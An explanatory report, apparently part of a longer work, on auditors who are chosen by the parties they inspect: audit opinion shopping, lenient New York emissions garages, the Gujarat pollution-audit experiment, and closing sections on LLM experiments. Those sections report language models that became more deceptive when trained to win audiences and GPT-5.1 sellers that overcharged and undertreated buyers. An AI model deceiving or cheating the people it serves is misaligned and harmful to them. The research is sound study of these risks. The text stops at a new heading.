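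An auditor must give an adverse opinion on internal controls if the company still has a "material weakness" at the end of its financial year, meaning a flaw serious enough that a material error in the accounts could reasonably go undetected. The auditor reports a less serious flaw, called a "significant deficiency", only to management and the audit committee. Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, point out that telling the two apart takes judgement, so honest auditors can disagree about the same flaw. Investors can often foresee a going-concern warning from a company's losses and missed debt payments, but they have almost no other way to learn about weak controls. A company therefore has more to gain from avoiding an adverse opinion on controls than from avoiding a going-concern warning.

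Reported material weaknesses fell from 629 in the first year of the new requirement to 141 in 2011. Many companies had improved their controls, but regulators also suspected lax testing. PCAOB inspectors examined audits over three years and found that in 15% of them the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion on controls.

### Why counting auditor changes misses shopping

Early American studies compared a company's last opinion from its old auditor with its first opinion from the new one. Companies that changed auditors after a going-concern warning were not significantly more likely to get a clean opinion the next time, and some researchers concluded that shopping for a clean opinion did not work.

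The test of whether switching auditors helped a company is how the new auditor's opinion compares with the one the old auditor would have given this year. Suppose 18% of the companies that switched had a bad opinion last year and 18% got one from their new auditor. If their finances had worsened, their old auditors might have given bad opinions to 30% of them this year. Switching would then have spared 12 companies in every hundred, even though the rate of bad opinions stayed the same.

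A company can also shop for a clean opinion without changing auditors. It can keep an auditor that is more lenient than a replacement would be, or it can threaten to leave and then stay once the auditor gives in.

### Lennox's method

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, dealt with this by estimating the opinion each company would have received from either choice.

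1. He collected data on companies that kept their auditors as well as companies that changed them.
2. He estimated how the chance of a bad opinion depends on last year's opinion, the company's finances and whether the auditor is new. A new auditor may give last year's opinion and the finances more or less weight than the old one would.
3. He used these estimates to calculate two chances of a bad opinion for every company, one if it stays (P₀) and one if it switches (P₁).
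4. He tested whether companies with a larger gain from switching, P₀ − P₁, switched more often, after allowing for other reasons to change auditors.

The numbers for these two companies are invented.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's opinion | Bad | Clean |
| Chance of a bad opinion if it stays | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of a bad opinion if it switches | 18% | 8% |
| Choice with the lower chance | Switch | Stay |

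Company A might switch auditors to save money, so its decision alone doesn't show that it was shopping for a clean opinion. But if companies didn't care about the opinion, those like A and those like B would switch equally often, other things being equal. If 10 in every 100 companies like A switch and only 3 in every 100 like B do, the difference is evidence of shopping.

Lennox found that British companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if those that kept their auditors had switched and those that switched had kept theirs. When he left out the companies that kept their auditors, he found no sign of shopping, which matched the results of the American studies.

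His later study applied the method to American companies from 1996 to 1998, with 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor and 828 in which it dismissed one. New auditors were less likely than old ones to repeat the previous year's opinion, whether good or bad. In the simpler version of his model, if a company had a bad opinion the previous year and a 30% chance of another from its old auditor, switching would lower that chance to about 11%. For a company with a clean opinion the previous year, switching would raise the chance of a bad one from 5% to about 7%.

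Lennox attributes 142 of the 828 dismissals, or 17%, to shopping because switching lowered the estimated chance of a bad opinion in those cases, but had no direct evidence of what the companies intended. In these 142 cases, the new auditor was on average 18 percentage points less likely to give a bad opinion than the old one. In the other 686, the new auditor was 1.7 points more likely to do so. Averaged over all the dismissals, switching therefore reduced the chance of a bad opinion by less than 2 points, which helps explain why the earlier studies had found nothing.

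### Opinions on internal controls

Newton and colleagues applied the method to opinions on internal controls and asked whether competition among auditors made shopping easier. They used 11,361 yearly observations from 2005 to 2011 of companies that began the year with one of the four large audit firms. Companies dismissed their auditor in 322 cases, moving to another of the four in 197, to a medium-sized firm in 90 and to a smaller one in 35.

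They measured competition within each metropolitan area in three ways. One was the concentration index described earlier, calculated from audit fees. The other two were gaps in fee share between the company's auditor and that auditor's closest rival, one measured across the whole area and the other within the company's industry there. A small gap suggests that the client has a close substitute for its auditor.

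The study reports coefficients, which are hard to interpret, so the last two columns below convert them into dismissal rates. The first of these columns is for a company that gains nothing from switching auditors, and the second is for one like company A, which would cut its chance of an adverse opinion by 12 percentage points. The conversion starts from the average dismissal rate in the whole sample, or from the average rate of early or late dismissals.

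| Dismissals | Coefficient on the gain from switching | Rate with no gain | Rate with a 12-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All markets | 1.0 | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| More competitive markets | 1.7 to 1.9 | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Less competitive markets | −0.4 to 0.2, not significant | 2.8% | No clear change |
| Early (first two quarters) | 0.4 to 0.5, not significant | 2.1% | No clear change |
| Late (third quarter onwards) | 2.3 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

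A gain of 12 points is unusual. For the middle half of the companies, the effect of switching on the chance of an adverse opinion would have ranged from a 0.3-point fall to a 4.1-point rise. So shopping probably had little effect on the average company's choice of auditor, though it could matter a great deal to a company expecting an adverse opinion.

The contrast between markets is also less sharp in a second version of the test, which uses the model's raw scores instead of probabilities. In that version, Newton and colleagues found opinion shopping in less competitive markets too, at between half and three-quarters of its strength in more competitive ones.

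The late dismissals are the most persuasive evidence in the study. Auditors usually decide on their opinion about controls late in the year or after it ends, so a company that wants to avoid a bad opinion has to wait until it can guess what the opinion will be. Lennox had found the same pattern in the 1990s. The dismissals he attributed to shopping came on average 49 days before the end of the company's year, compared with 105 days for the others. In the later study, 54% of companies that dismissed their auditor late moved to a medium-sized or small firm, compared with 33% of those that dismissed theirs early.

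The evidence was weaker when Newton and colleagues counted only moves between the four large firms. The study of rival firms' bids described earlier, which linked competition to more reliable audits, also covered only those four. The two findings are therefore compatible, since competition among large firms with valuable reputations may improve audits while smaller firms may give some clients an easier way to get a clean opinion.

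Newton and colleagues looked at 1,124 cases in which an auditor had reported no material weakness but the company's accounts later turned out to be wrong. They found signs of shopping there too. But shopping was no more common in 2008–11 than in 2005–07, so it can't explain why auditors reported fewer and fewer weaknesses.

### Going-concern warnings

The same study found no sign that companies shopped to avoid going-concern warnings. But it was poorly suited to finding any, because clients of the large audit firms are mostly healthy and fewer than 1% of its observations involved such a warning.

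Chung, Sonu and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion shopping to avoid going concern audit opinion and subsequent audit quality*, applied Lennox's method to companies at real risk of the warning, each of which had reported a loss or negative operating cash flow that year. The sample had 11,628 yearly observations of about 3,560 American companies, according to the American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019), and covered 2004 to 2012, according to the trade publication Compliance Week.

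Chung and colleagues classified 57% of the companies as shopping for a clean opinion. Auditors gave going-concern warnings to 16% of these shoppers, compared with 28% of the other companies. Among 142 companies that went bankrupt, 45% of the shoppers had received a clean opinion beforehand, compared with 19% of the others.

The 57% figure probably overstates how common shopping is. Most companies keep their auditor in any given year, and the method counts them as shoppers if staying happened to carry the lower risk. Suppose 95% of companies keep their auditors out of habit, and staying is the safer choice for 58% of companies. The method would then label about 57% of all companies as shoppers, even if none had considered the opinion.

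Companies that switched to an auditor less likely to give them an unfavorable opinion had to restate their accounts more often, and their auditors missed more bankruptcies. Chung and colleagues found little such effect among companies that shopped by keeping their auditor. If switching had merely replaced an over-strict auditor with an accurate one, missed bankruptcies and restatements shouldn't have become more common.

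Chung and colleagues suggest that new auditors give in to clients more easily because they still have to recover their start-up costs. That doesn't follow from DeAngelo's model, in which a new auditor has the same later profits to lose as an established one. Their other explanations are more convincing. A company willing to pay to switch auditors probably has a strong reason to avoid the warning, and the audit firms that took on many such clients tended to be smaller, with less reputation to protect. Those firms also did worse audits for their other clients, on average.

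The same four researchers found in an earlier version of this work, *Auditor switching for opinion shopping, and subsequent audit quality and audit fee* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2014), that companies that switched auditors to shop for a clean opinion paid their new auditors significantly higher fees. The new auditors were therefore not winning these clients by charging less. The companies may have been paying for leniency, or the auditors may have charged more because a distressed client is more likely to involve them in a lawsuit.

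Companies shop for opinions on their internal controls more often when investors are optimistic, especially if they have few institutional shareholders, according to a separate research summary from the American Accounting Association. This resembles the rating model described earlier, in which rating inflation increases in booms.

### What the method can't observe

No one can observe the opinion a company would have received from the auditor it didn't choose. Lennox's method estimates it from other companies with similar accounts, but managers know things the accounts don't show. A company might hire a capable finance director who repairs its controls and also brings in a new auditor. It would then deserve its clean opinion, but could look in the data as if it had shopped for one. Newton and colleagues allow for recent changes of chief executive or finance director, but not for how good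 the new executive is.

In both American studies, a company gains most from switching auditors if it had a bad opinion the year before. But companies also dismiss auditors after bad opinions for other reasons, such as a damaged relationship. Newton and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Ettredge and others, which found that companies with adverse opinions on controls dismissed their auditors more often and tended to choose better ones afterwards. Newton and colleagues' dismissal model doesn't control for last year's opinion on controls, so some of these changes could be mistaken for shopping. The timing of the dismissals suggests that this isn't the full explanation, because a company angry about last year's opinion has little reason to wait until the second half of this year to dismiss its auditor.

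Some switches may make audit opinions more accurate. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) examines American companies that moved between offices of a single audit firm from 2000 to 2017. Companies avoided going-concern warnings by switching, but successful shopping was more common among those with a low risk of bankruptcy. These companies tended to choose offices that gave few false warnings, and their later earnings figures were more reliable than those of unsuccessful shoppers. They seem to have been escaping an over-strict auditor more than hiding bad news. Chung and colleagues found worse outcomes among distressed companies, so the effect of a switch may depend on the company's financial condition.

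The measures of local competition may also reflect differences between areas other than competitive pressure. In the data that Newton and colleagues used, companies in competitive areas looked similar to those elsewhere and were only slightly more likely to report a loss, for example. But competitive areas may have more small audit firms, and having a lenient one available could matter more than pressure on the others. A company may also look for an auditor outside its own area, as the comparison of cities and industries showed.

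Even if competition caused more shopping, clients may have found auditors who sincerely considered their weaknesses minor. The method can't separate this from catering. It also can't separate fear from leniency, because if auditors generally give in to threats, the estimated chance of a bad opinion is already lower for a client that stays with its auditor.

### Disclosure, audit committees and rotation

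In 1988 the SEC amended its rules to make changes of auditor more visible "in potential opinion shopping situations", as its chairman put it. When Lennox wrote in 2002, American listed companies had to report a change promptly and disclose any disagreements with the old auditor, any unfavourable opinions in the previous two years, and whether the audit committee had approved the change. The departing auditor separately notified the SEC. British companies didn't even have to tell the London Stock Exchange about a change.

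Lennox found opinion shopping in both countries, so the American rules did not prevent it. They may still have reduced it, since an earlier study found that share prices fell when a company disclosed a disagreement with its auditor. But only 163 of the 828 companies in Lennox's American sample gave a reason for the dismissal in their notices, most often that they wanted to pay lower fees.

Audit committees seem to have recognised shopping but often failed to stop it. They approved 38% of the dismissals that Lennox attributed to shopping and 65% of the others. A missing approval could mean that the committee had not been involved, so Lennox checked how often committees met. They met about as often when the company was shopping as when it wasn't, which suggests they had considered these dismissals and objected. Independent members were more likely to leave a committee that had disapproved.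 They may have resigned in protest, or management may have removed them.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act put committees of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, so management should no longer be able to dismiss an auditor against the committee's wishes. Chung and colleagues found that shopping to avoid going-concern warnings fell sharply in 2004–06, soon after the reforms, but later returned to its earlier level. Newton and colleagues also found companies shopping for opinions on their controls, all of it under the new rules. Independent committees evidently don't remove a company's interest in a clean opinion. Committee members may believe management's account of a dispute, and an adverse opinion reflects badly on them too.

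Compulsory rotation would go further by making companies change audit firms after a fixed number of years. A company could no longer keep a lenient auditor indefinitely, and an auditor in its last permitted year would have no future fees from that client to lose. The PCAOB asked for comments on the idea in 2011 and dropped it in 2013 after strong opposition from companies and politicians. The European Union introduced a rotation rule in 2016, partly to increase competition, according to the American Accounting Association's *As audit competition increases, so does corporate opinion-shopping*.

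Critics argue that mandatory audit firm rotation could make opinion shopping easier. A former chief executive of Deloitte told the PCAOB that companies could disguise shopping by presenting a voluntary change of auditor as a mandatory one. Audit firms would also have to compete for new clients more often, which worries Newton and colleagues because they found more shopping in competitive markets.

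Lennox (1998), in *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, found that British companies switched auditors to avoid unfavourable reports between 1987 and 1994. He also found that switching made audit reports less accurate, because the new auditor knew less about the company, and warned that compulsory rotation could do the same. Voluntary switches are an imperfect guide to compulsory rotation, though, because companies with something to hide are over-represented among those that choose to switch, but not when every company has to.

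American law already requires audit firms to replace the partner in charge every five years, which keeps more of the firm's knowledge of the client than replacing the whole firm would. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that Spanish companies shopped successfully by changing audit firms but not by changing partners within a firm. A 2016 study by Chen and others found shopping between partners in China, so the Spanish result may not hold where partners have more freedom to set their own standards.

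## Vehicle inspectors in New York and pollution auditors in Gujarat

In credit ratings and company audits, several possible causes of leniency tend to change together. For example, Fitch grew during a boom in bond sales, and S&P started charging issuers and competing for their fees at the same time. The causes are easier to separate in two markets for pollution checks. In New York State, car owners pay private garages a fixed price for an emissions test, and the number of rival garages varies from place to place. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, until an experiment took that choice away from half of the participating factories. In both places, the outsiders are the people who live with the pollution.

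### Emissions tests in New York

New York licenses repair shops, car dealers and petrol stations to test cars' emissions. The state sets the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price. They can attract customers by offering quicker service or by passing cars that ought to fail.

Garages earn little from the test, but a regular customer is valuable. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites an estimate that a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee costs its owner more than $2,200 a year in service and repairs, and garages typically keep about half of such spending as gross profit. Failing a car can bring in a repair job immediately, but the owner can go elsewhere for a second test, and a car that still fails after $450 of repairs gets a one-year exemption. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the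 same garage the next year, and garages with more rivals nearby were more likely to lose them.

Cars built since 1996 have a computer that checks the engine and emissions controls for faults. When it finds one, it turns on a warning light and stores a code. Inspectors test the car by reading this computer. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the codes just before the test, so the computer also has several "readiness indicators". Erasing the codes resets these indicators, and they return only after substantial driving. A car with too many missing indicators fails. Some mechanics get round this by connecting the test equipment to a healthy car of the same make and model.

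Bennett and colleagues obtained the results of all 28 million tests of this type from 2007 to 2010, at 11,423 garages. Cars passed 93% of them. To measure competition, the researchers counted the other garages within 0.2 miles of each garage, about two city blocks. Garages had an average of 1.6 rivals within that distance, and nearly half had none.

| Tests compared | Change in the pass rate for each extra garage nearby (percentage points) |
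|---|---|
| All tests, without controls | +0.07 |
| All tests, with controls | +0.09 |
| Cars from model years 1996–2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from model year 2001 onwards | 0.00 |
| Ordinary makes | +0.11 |
| Luxury makes | −0.06, not significant |
| Garages open for more than a year | +0.07 |
| Garages in their first year | +0.29 |
| Garages that test only their owner's vehicles | −0.82 |

After controlling for other factors, each extra rival turned about one failure in 80 into a pass. The first rival had roughly three times that effect, and pass rates kept rising until a garage had five or six rivals. Competition mainly made strict garages less common. Of the garages that never had a rival nearby, 10.9% were among the strictest tenth of garages in the state, compared with 9.1% of the others.

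### Lenient garages or cleaner cars

Nobody measured the cars' true emissions, so a high pass rate could mean that garages in busy areas tested better cars. The controls account for make and model, age, mileage, the year of the test and the area (the first three digits of the postal code), but not for how well owners maintained their cars.

Bennett and colleagues therefore looked for groups of cars and garages that competition should not affect. The most useful comparison is between older and newer cars. Under a federal rule, a car from 2000 or earlier can pass with two readiness indicators missing, but a car from 2001 or later can have only one missing, so erasing the codes works better on older cars. In a University of California experiment, half of the faulty cars could pass after an erasure if the rule allowed two missing indicators, and allowing only one halved the opportunity to cheat.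 In New York, extra rivals raised the pass rate for the older cars but not for the newer ones. Better maintenance in busy areas would probably have raised the pass rate for both.

However, the comparison covers all older and newer cars, not just models from either side of the 2001 change. Older cars also need more repairs, so garages have more reason to keep their owners happy. The difference could come from that motive as well as easier cheating, but both explanations involve leniency.

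The results for luxury cars also support this. Their owners were less likely than other owners to switch garages when there were alternatives nearby, and competing garages had no significant effect on the cars' pass rates.

The last row of the table is harder to explain. Cities, universities and utilities run 442 garages that test only their own vehicles. These garages have no customers to lose, so nearby competitors shouldn't affect their pass rates. Yet each extra neighbour was associated with a pass rate 0.82 points lower. Being close to other garages evidently doesn't raise pass rates by itself, for instance by helping mechanics learn tricks from each other. The size of the drop also suggests that vehicles in areas with more garages differ in ways the controls miss. If ordinary cars in those areas are also in worse condition, the true effect of competition is larger than the estimate.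 However, police cars and utility vans may not be representative of ordinary cars, and they account for only about 0.5% of the tests.

Bennett and colleagues also conclude that new garages lead a "race to the bottom", but their estimates imply that most new garages were somewhat stricter than established ones. New garages' pass rates did respond more strongly to rivals, but a new garage with no neighbours had a pass rate about 1 percentage point lower than an established one. A new garage was more lenient only if it had at least five neighbours, as about 6% of garages did.

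### How much the rivals mattered

The researchers estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no garage had another nearby. That is about 2% of the failures recorded in those four years. They equate the extra pollution with that of a million more cars, which is too high because they assume that each wrongly passed car pollutes 20 times as much as the average. That figure describes the worst 1% of cars, whereas 7% of tests end in failure. Even with that assumption, 39,000 cars would pollute as much as 780,000 average cars, not a million.

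The 2% could understate the effect of competition, since a garage with no rival within two blocks may have several within a mile. It also doesn't measure the total amount of cheating. Earlier studies of an older exhaust test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed.

Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't firmly establish cause and effect, because garages choose where to open. Their main tests also compare garages in different places rather than following one garage as rivals arrive. Pass rates could be higher in busy areas because drivers there find consistently lenient garages more easily, and strict garages might close sooner where customers have alternatives. In either case, competition would raise pass rates without any garage becoming more lenient to attract customers.

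In 2010 state officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Those penalties affected only about 1.5% of the garages in the data, so a garage that occasionally passed a faulty car for a good customer ran a fairly small risk of punishment.

### Factories that hired their own auditors

Farmers in Gujarat went to court in 1995 because the state had not stopped factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the High Court responded by requiring independent audits of polluting factories, in addition to the state's inspections. (3ie, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, helped fund the later experiment.) Each factory hired an audit firm, which had to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state's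 pollution control board.

The scheme had many of the safeguards that reformers recommend for company audits. An audit firm could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factory owners all thought the reports were unreliable. One official, quoted by the HKS Case Program (2016) at Harvard, said the board suspected some auditors but "had no proof". A group of factory owners sued to abolish the audits, complaining that the board never used them, and lost in 2010.

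The low price of audits was also suspicious. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Auditors must often have skipped some measurements. An auditor that has agreed the result in advance doesn't need to take samples, so price competition rewarded the auditors that did the least work. Inspectors can therefore compete through leniency even without fixed prices like New York's.

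### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution board and studied all 473 factories that needed this type of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly put 233 of the 473 under new rules and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before.

1. The researchers assigned each of the 233 factories an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
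2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

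Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated the auditors' measurements at some factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution under both sets of rules.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that most factories' boiler smoke was just within the legal limit for particles, 150 milligrams per cubic metre. They placed 73% of factories between 112.5 and 150, and only 7% above the limit. When the colleges repeated the measurements, only 19% of factories were in that range and 59% were over the limit.

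| | Factory chose and paid its auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeated particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the repeated readings didn't, as they would have if factories had been aiming to stay barely legal. The auditors also reported too few very low readings. This makes sense if they hadn't measured anything and had written down a figure unlikely to attract attention, whereas a wish to please the client can't explain why they hid good results.

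The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both sets of rules at once, and firms in this position reported more honestly where a factory had not chosen them. Their auditors already knew how to measure accurately and did so when the arrangement rewarded it. The drop in false reports therefore can't be explained by better auditors volunteering for the new scheme.

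### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, because the dirtiest factories made almost all of the reductions. Accurate reports changed these factories' behaviour because the board acted on the reports and responded most harshly to the worst violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of its actions against factories that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10% of those against factories only slightly over.

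The size of the reduction in pollution is less certain than the change in the auditors' reports. A few factories under the old rules had extremely high readings, and limiting the influence of the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimated reduction from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to believe those readings, such as the factories' records of earlier violations.

The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory, including the repeated measurements, the auditors' extra work and new pollution equipment, and that the cleaner air and water were worth about $7,300 per factory. They call these figures far from definitive, because their estimate of pollution's harm may not apply to Gujarat and the costs exclude running the new equipment.

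### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment is the strongest evidence so far that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make the same auditors more honest. It can't show how much each change contributed, because every factory under the new rules got all of them together. The sample was too small to test them separately.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depended on each other. Paying auditors a fixed fee from a central fund achieves little if factories can still pick lenient ones. If auditors are assigned at random but nobody checks their work, they can collect the fee and invent the readings, or take a bribe. Checks without random assignment would raise the risk of being caught, but a reputation for leniency would still attract clients.

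The experiment offers some evidence on the separate parts of the new rules. When accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, the pollution they reported under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reports under the old rules hardly changed. But the researchers had also just shown the auditors how their first year's readings scored, so the auditors may have been reacting to proof that someone was comparing the figures.

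Tentative results also suggest that checks help even when the factory still chooses the auditor. After the colleges repeated an auditor's measurements at factories under the old rules, that auditor reported more accurately at other factories under those rules. Higher pay alone probably does not explain the improvement, because the average fee rose by 21,000 rupees while honest measurement added about 26,000 to an auditor's costs.

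The Gujarat experiment didn't vary the number of audit firms either. The new rules ended competition for the 233 factories, because an auditor's report could no longer win or lose it a client. The results therefore don't show whether auditors are more honest when fewer firms compete. The New York study compares different numbers of rivals, but without random assignment. Together, the two studies make it likely that competition does harm when the inspected party chooses the inspector, and that taking away this choice, with checks in place, removes much of the harm.

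The scheme would need some changes to work for company audits. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where start-up costs are high, as they are in accounting. Repeating a company audit would also cost far more than taking another sample of smoke or water.

### Adoption since the experiment

Gujarat kept part of the scheme. The board's leaders approved it in 2012, but the High Court also had to agree, so it took effect only in 2015. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, says in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that software now assigns auditors at random across the state and factories pay a fixed price. J-PAL describes this as an expansion of the reforms the economists tested. But 3ie found that as of 2019 the board had not introduced the repeated measurements at factories, and that officials only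 reviewed the auditors' paperwork. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted the suggestions that were "practicable".

That omission matters because the checks may account for much of the experiment's success. Without them, officials can't easily tell whether an assigned auditor took any samples. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports how accurate the audits have been since 2015, so we can't assume that the scheme Gujarat now runs works as well as the experiment did.

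Other Indian states showed interest in the scheme but had not adopted it by 2019. The pollution boards of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted widely on versions of it but left their rules unchanged. Gujarat already had independent pollution auditors because of its court case. The other two states did not, and a new requirement would have been open to legal challenge. India's national clean air programme encouraged states to adopt the scheme, and the American environmental regulator cited the experiment in its guidance.

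Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. The American proposal to assign raters to structured securities would have created an exception, but the SEC never adopted it. Similar ideas for auditing AI companies are also still proposals. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours letting a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends moving away from direct financial dependence on the audited company before the industry grows much larger, but warns that few people have the necessary expertise and that many of them have ties to the companies. Finding qualified auditors was easier in Gujarat, where 42 certified audit firms were working in the first year of the experiment.

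## Experiments with AI models that compete for customers

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write suitable replies to its input. Its developer can train it further to favour certain kinds of reply. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as email or a bank account, and its principal is the person or company it acts for. Researchers can put copies of a model into a market, give them a reason to mislead someone, and check every claim they make against the truth. This is much harder to do with audit firms. However, the experimental markets are artificial, and the buyers in them are usually language models too.

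### Training models on what wins customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether a model becomes less honest when its training rewards whatever wins over an audience. For sales, the training worked like this:

1. The model read a real product description from Amazon and wrote two sales pitches. Its instructions were to stay true to the description.
2. Twenty simulated buyers each chose one of the pitches and commented on both. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played these buyers from short biographies, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
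3. The researchers trained the model to write more like the pitch that most buyers had chosen.
4. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the buyers' comments.

They did the same with campaign speeches based on politicians' biographies and social media posts based on news articles. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles in each setting. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then checked the results for deception. It flagged sales pitches that would probably count as unfair or deceptive business practices, and any number in a speech or post that wasn't in the source. For example, one trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article reported at least 78.

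The table shows the results of the version that included the buyers' comments.

| Setting and model | Share of choices won against the untrained model | Texts flagged before training | Texts flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
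| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with 14% more deceptive marketing, but those two figures come from different training methods. The two figures it pairs for elections come from different models.

The 14% increase is also very small in absolute terms, from about 23 flagged pitches in 1,024 to about 27. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks it flagged the same number before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the other check. The rise in Qwen's invented numbers on social media is much more convincing, because it was large and all three checks gave similar results.

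When El and Zou replaced the biographies with simple profiles of age, sex, education, income and residence, the results were weaker. On average, deceptive sales pitches still increased by 18% and populist language in speeches by 19%, but invented numbers in speeches did not increase.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them over the untrained model's in 56% of 925 comparisons. False claims can't explain most of that advantage, because GPT-4o flagged them in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches. Even if every flagged pitch had won, that would have added only about 1.3 percentage points to the model's share. The model mostly won by writing more appealing pitches, and the extra deception was a by-product.

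The study varied how strongly training rewarded success but kept the amount of competition constant. It always used two pitches, and during training the same model generated both. A lone seller trained on whether buyers bought its product might have learned to exaggerate just as much.

The buyers, voters and readers neither hired nor paid the model, so they count as outsiders. But unlike the investors who relied on inflated bond ratings, they decided which model won. A rating agency gains from a false grade because its client wants one, whereas these models gained only if the people they misled didn't notice. The simulated audiences had no way to check a claim and never bought from the same seller twice. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented information.

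### Sellers who know more than their buyers

A car owner often can't tell whether an expensive repair was necessary, even afterwards. Economists call such services credence goods. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 act as four sellers and four buyers in this kind of market.

Each buyer has a small or a big problem, with equal chance, and only the sellers know which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and cures only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and cures both. A cure is worth 10 to the buyer, who can also stay out of the market and keep 1.6. Sellers post a price for each treatment, and a buyer who picks a seller must accept the treatment and price that seller then chooses. The seller can give too little treatment, give too much, or charge the expensive price for the cheap treatment.

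In a single round, sellers given no goal and sellers told to maximise their own payoff always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Sellers given no goal priced the expensive treatment at about 8. A buyer who pays 8 for a treatment that works half the time loses 3 on average, so buyers stayed away and the market collapsed. Telling sellers to care about fairness or the joint payoff ended most of the cheating. But sellers told to care about the joint payoff set prices so low that they lost money, which a real business could not keep doing.

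Making sellers liable for curing the problem brought all the buyers back, and every buyer got a cure, though sellers without a social goal still overcharged. The rule worked because sellers in the game could no longer give too little treatment. A real court would first have to find out that a seller had undertreated a buyer and then prove it.

Erlei and Meub also let the same group play for 16 rounds. Prices fell, most buyers returned, and the sellers kept cheating. The next table shows how often sellers gave the cheap treatment for a big problem. The figures for people come from a 2011 laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter with almost the same rules.

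| What buyers could observe | People | GPT-5.1, no goal | GPT-5.1, own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the treatment nor which seller was which | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Which seller was which | 64% | 87% | 100% |
| The treatment | 53% | 100% | 97% |
| Both | 36% | 99% | 100% |

In theory, competition should make sellers honest when buyers can see which treatment they receive and sellers must charge the posted price for it. A seller that charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one makes a profit of 1 either way, so it has no reason to give the wrong one. Buyers who understand this should go to that seller, and its rivals would have to match its prices. But the AI buyers looked for low prices and ignored the profit on each treatment. Sellers therefore competed on price and kept cheating, much as the market for cheap pollution audits in Gujarat rewarded the auditors who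 did the least work.

Hörner's argument that rivalry supports honesty depends on customers leaving after a bad experience. In half of these markets, buyers could recognise a seller who had failed to cure them, but they kept buying if the price was low enough. The victims were customers who chose and paid the seller. Outsiders would have had even less influence, because they have no purchase to withhold.

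The experiment doesn't show whether sellers would have cheated less if there had been fewer of them. Erlei and Meub ran only competitive markets, while the 2011 experiment examined the role of competition. They also used only one model, GPT-5.1, and told it to act as a participant in an experiment and find a strategy. Sellers could cheat without making a false statement, so the model may have treated cheating as a legitimate move in a game.

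### A year of running rival businesses

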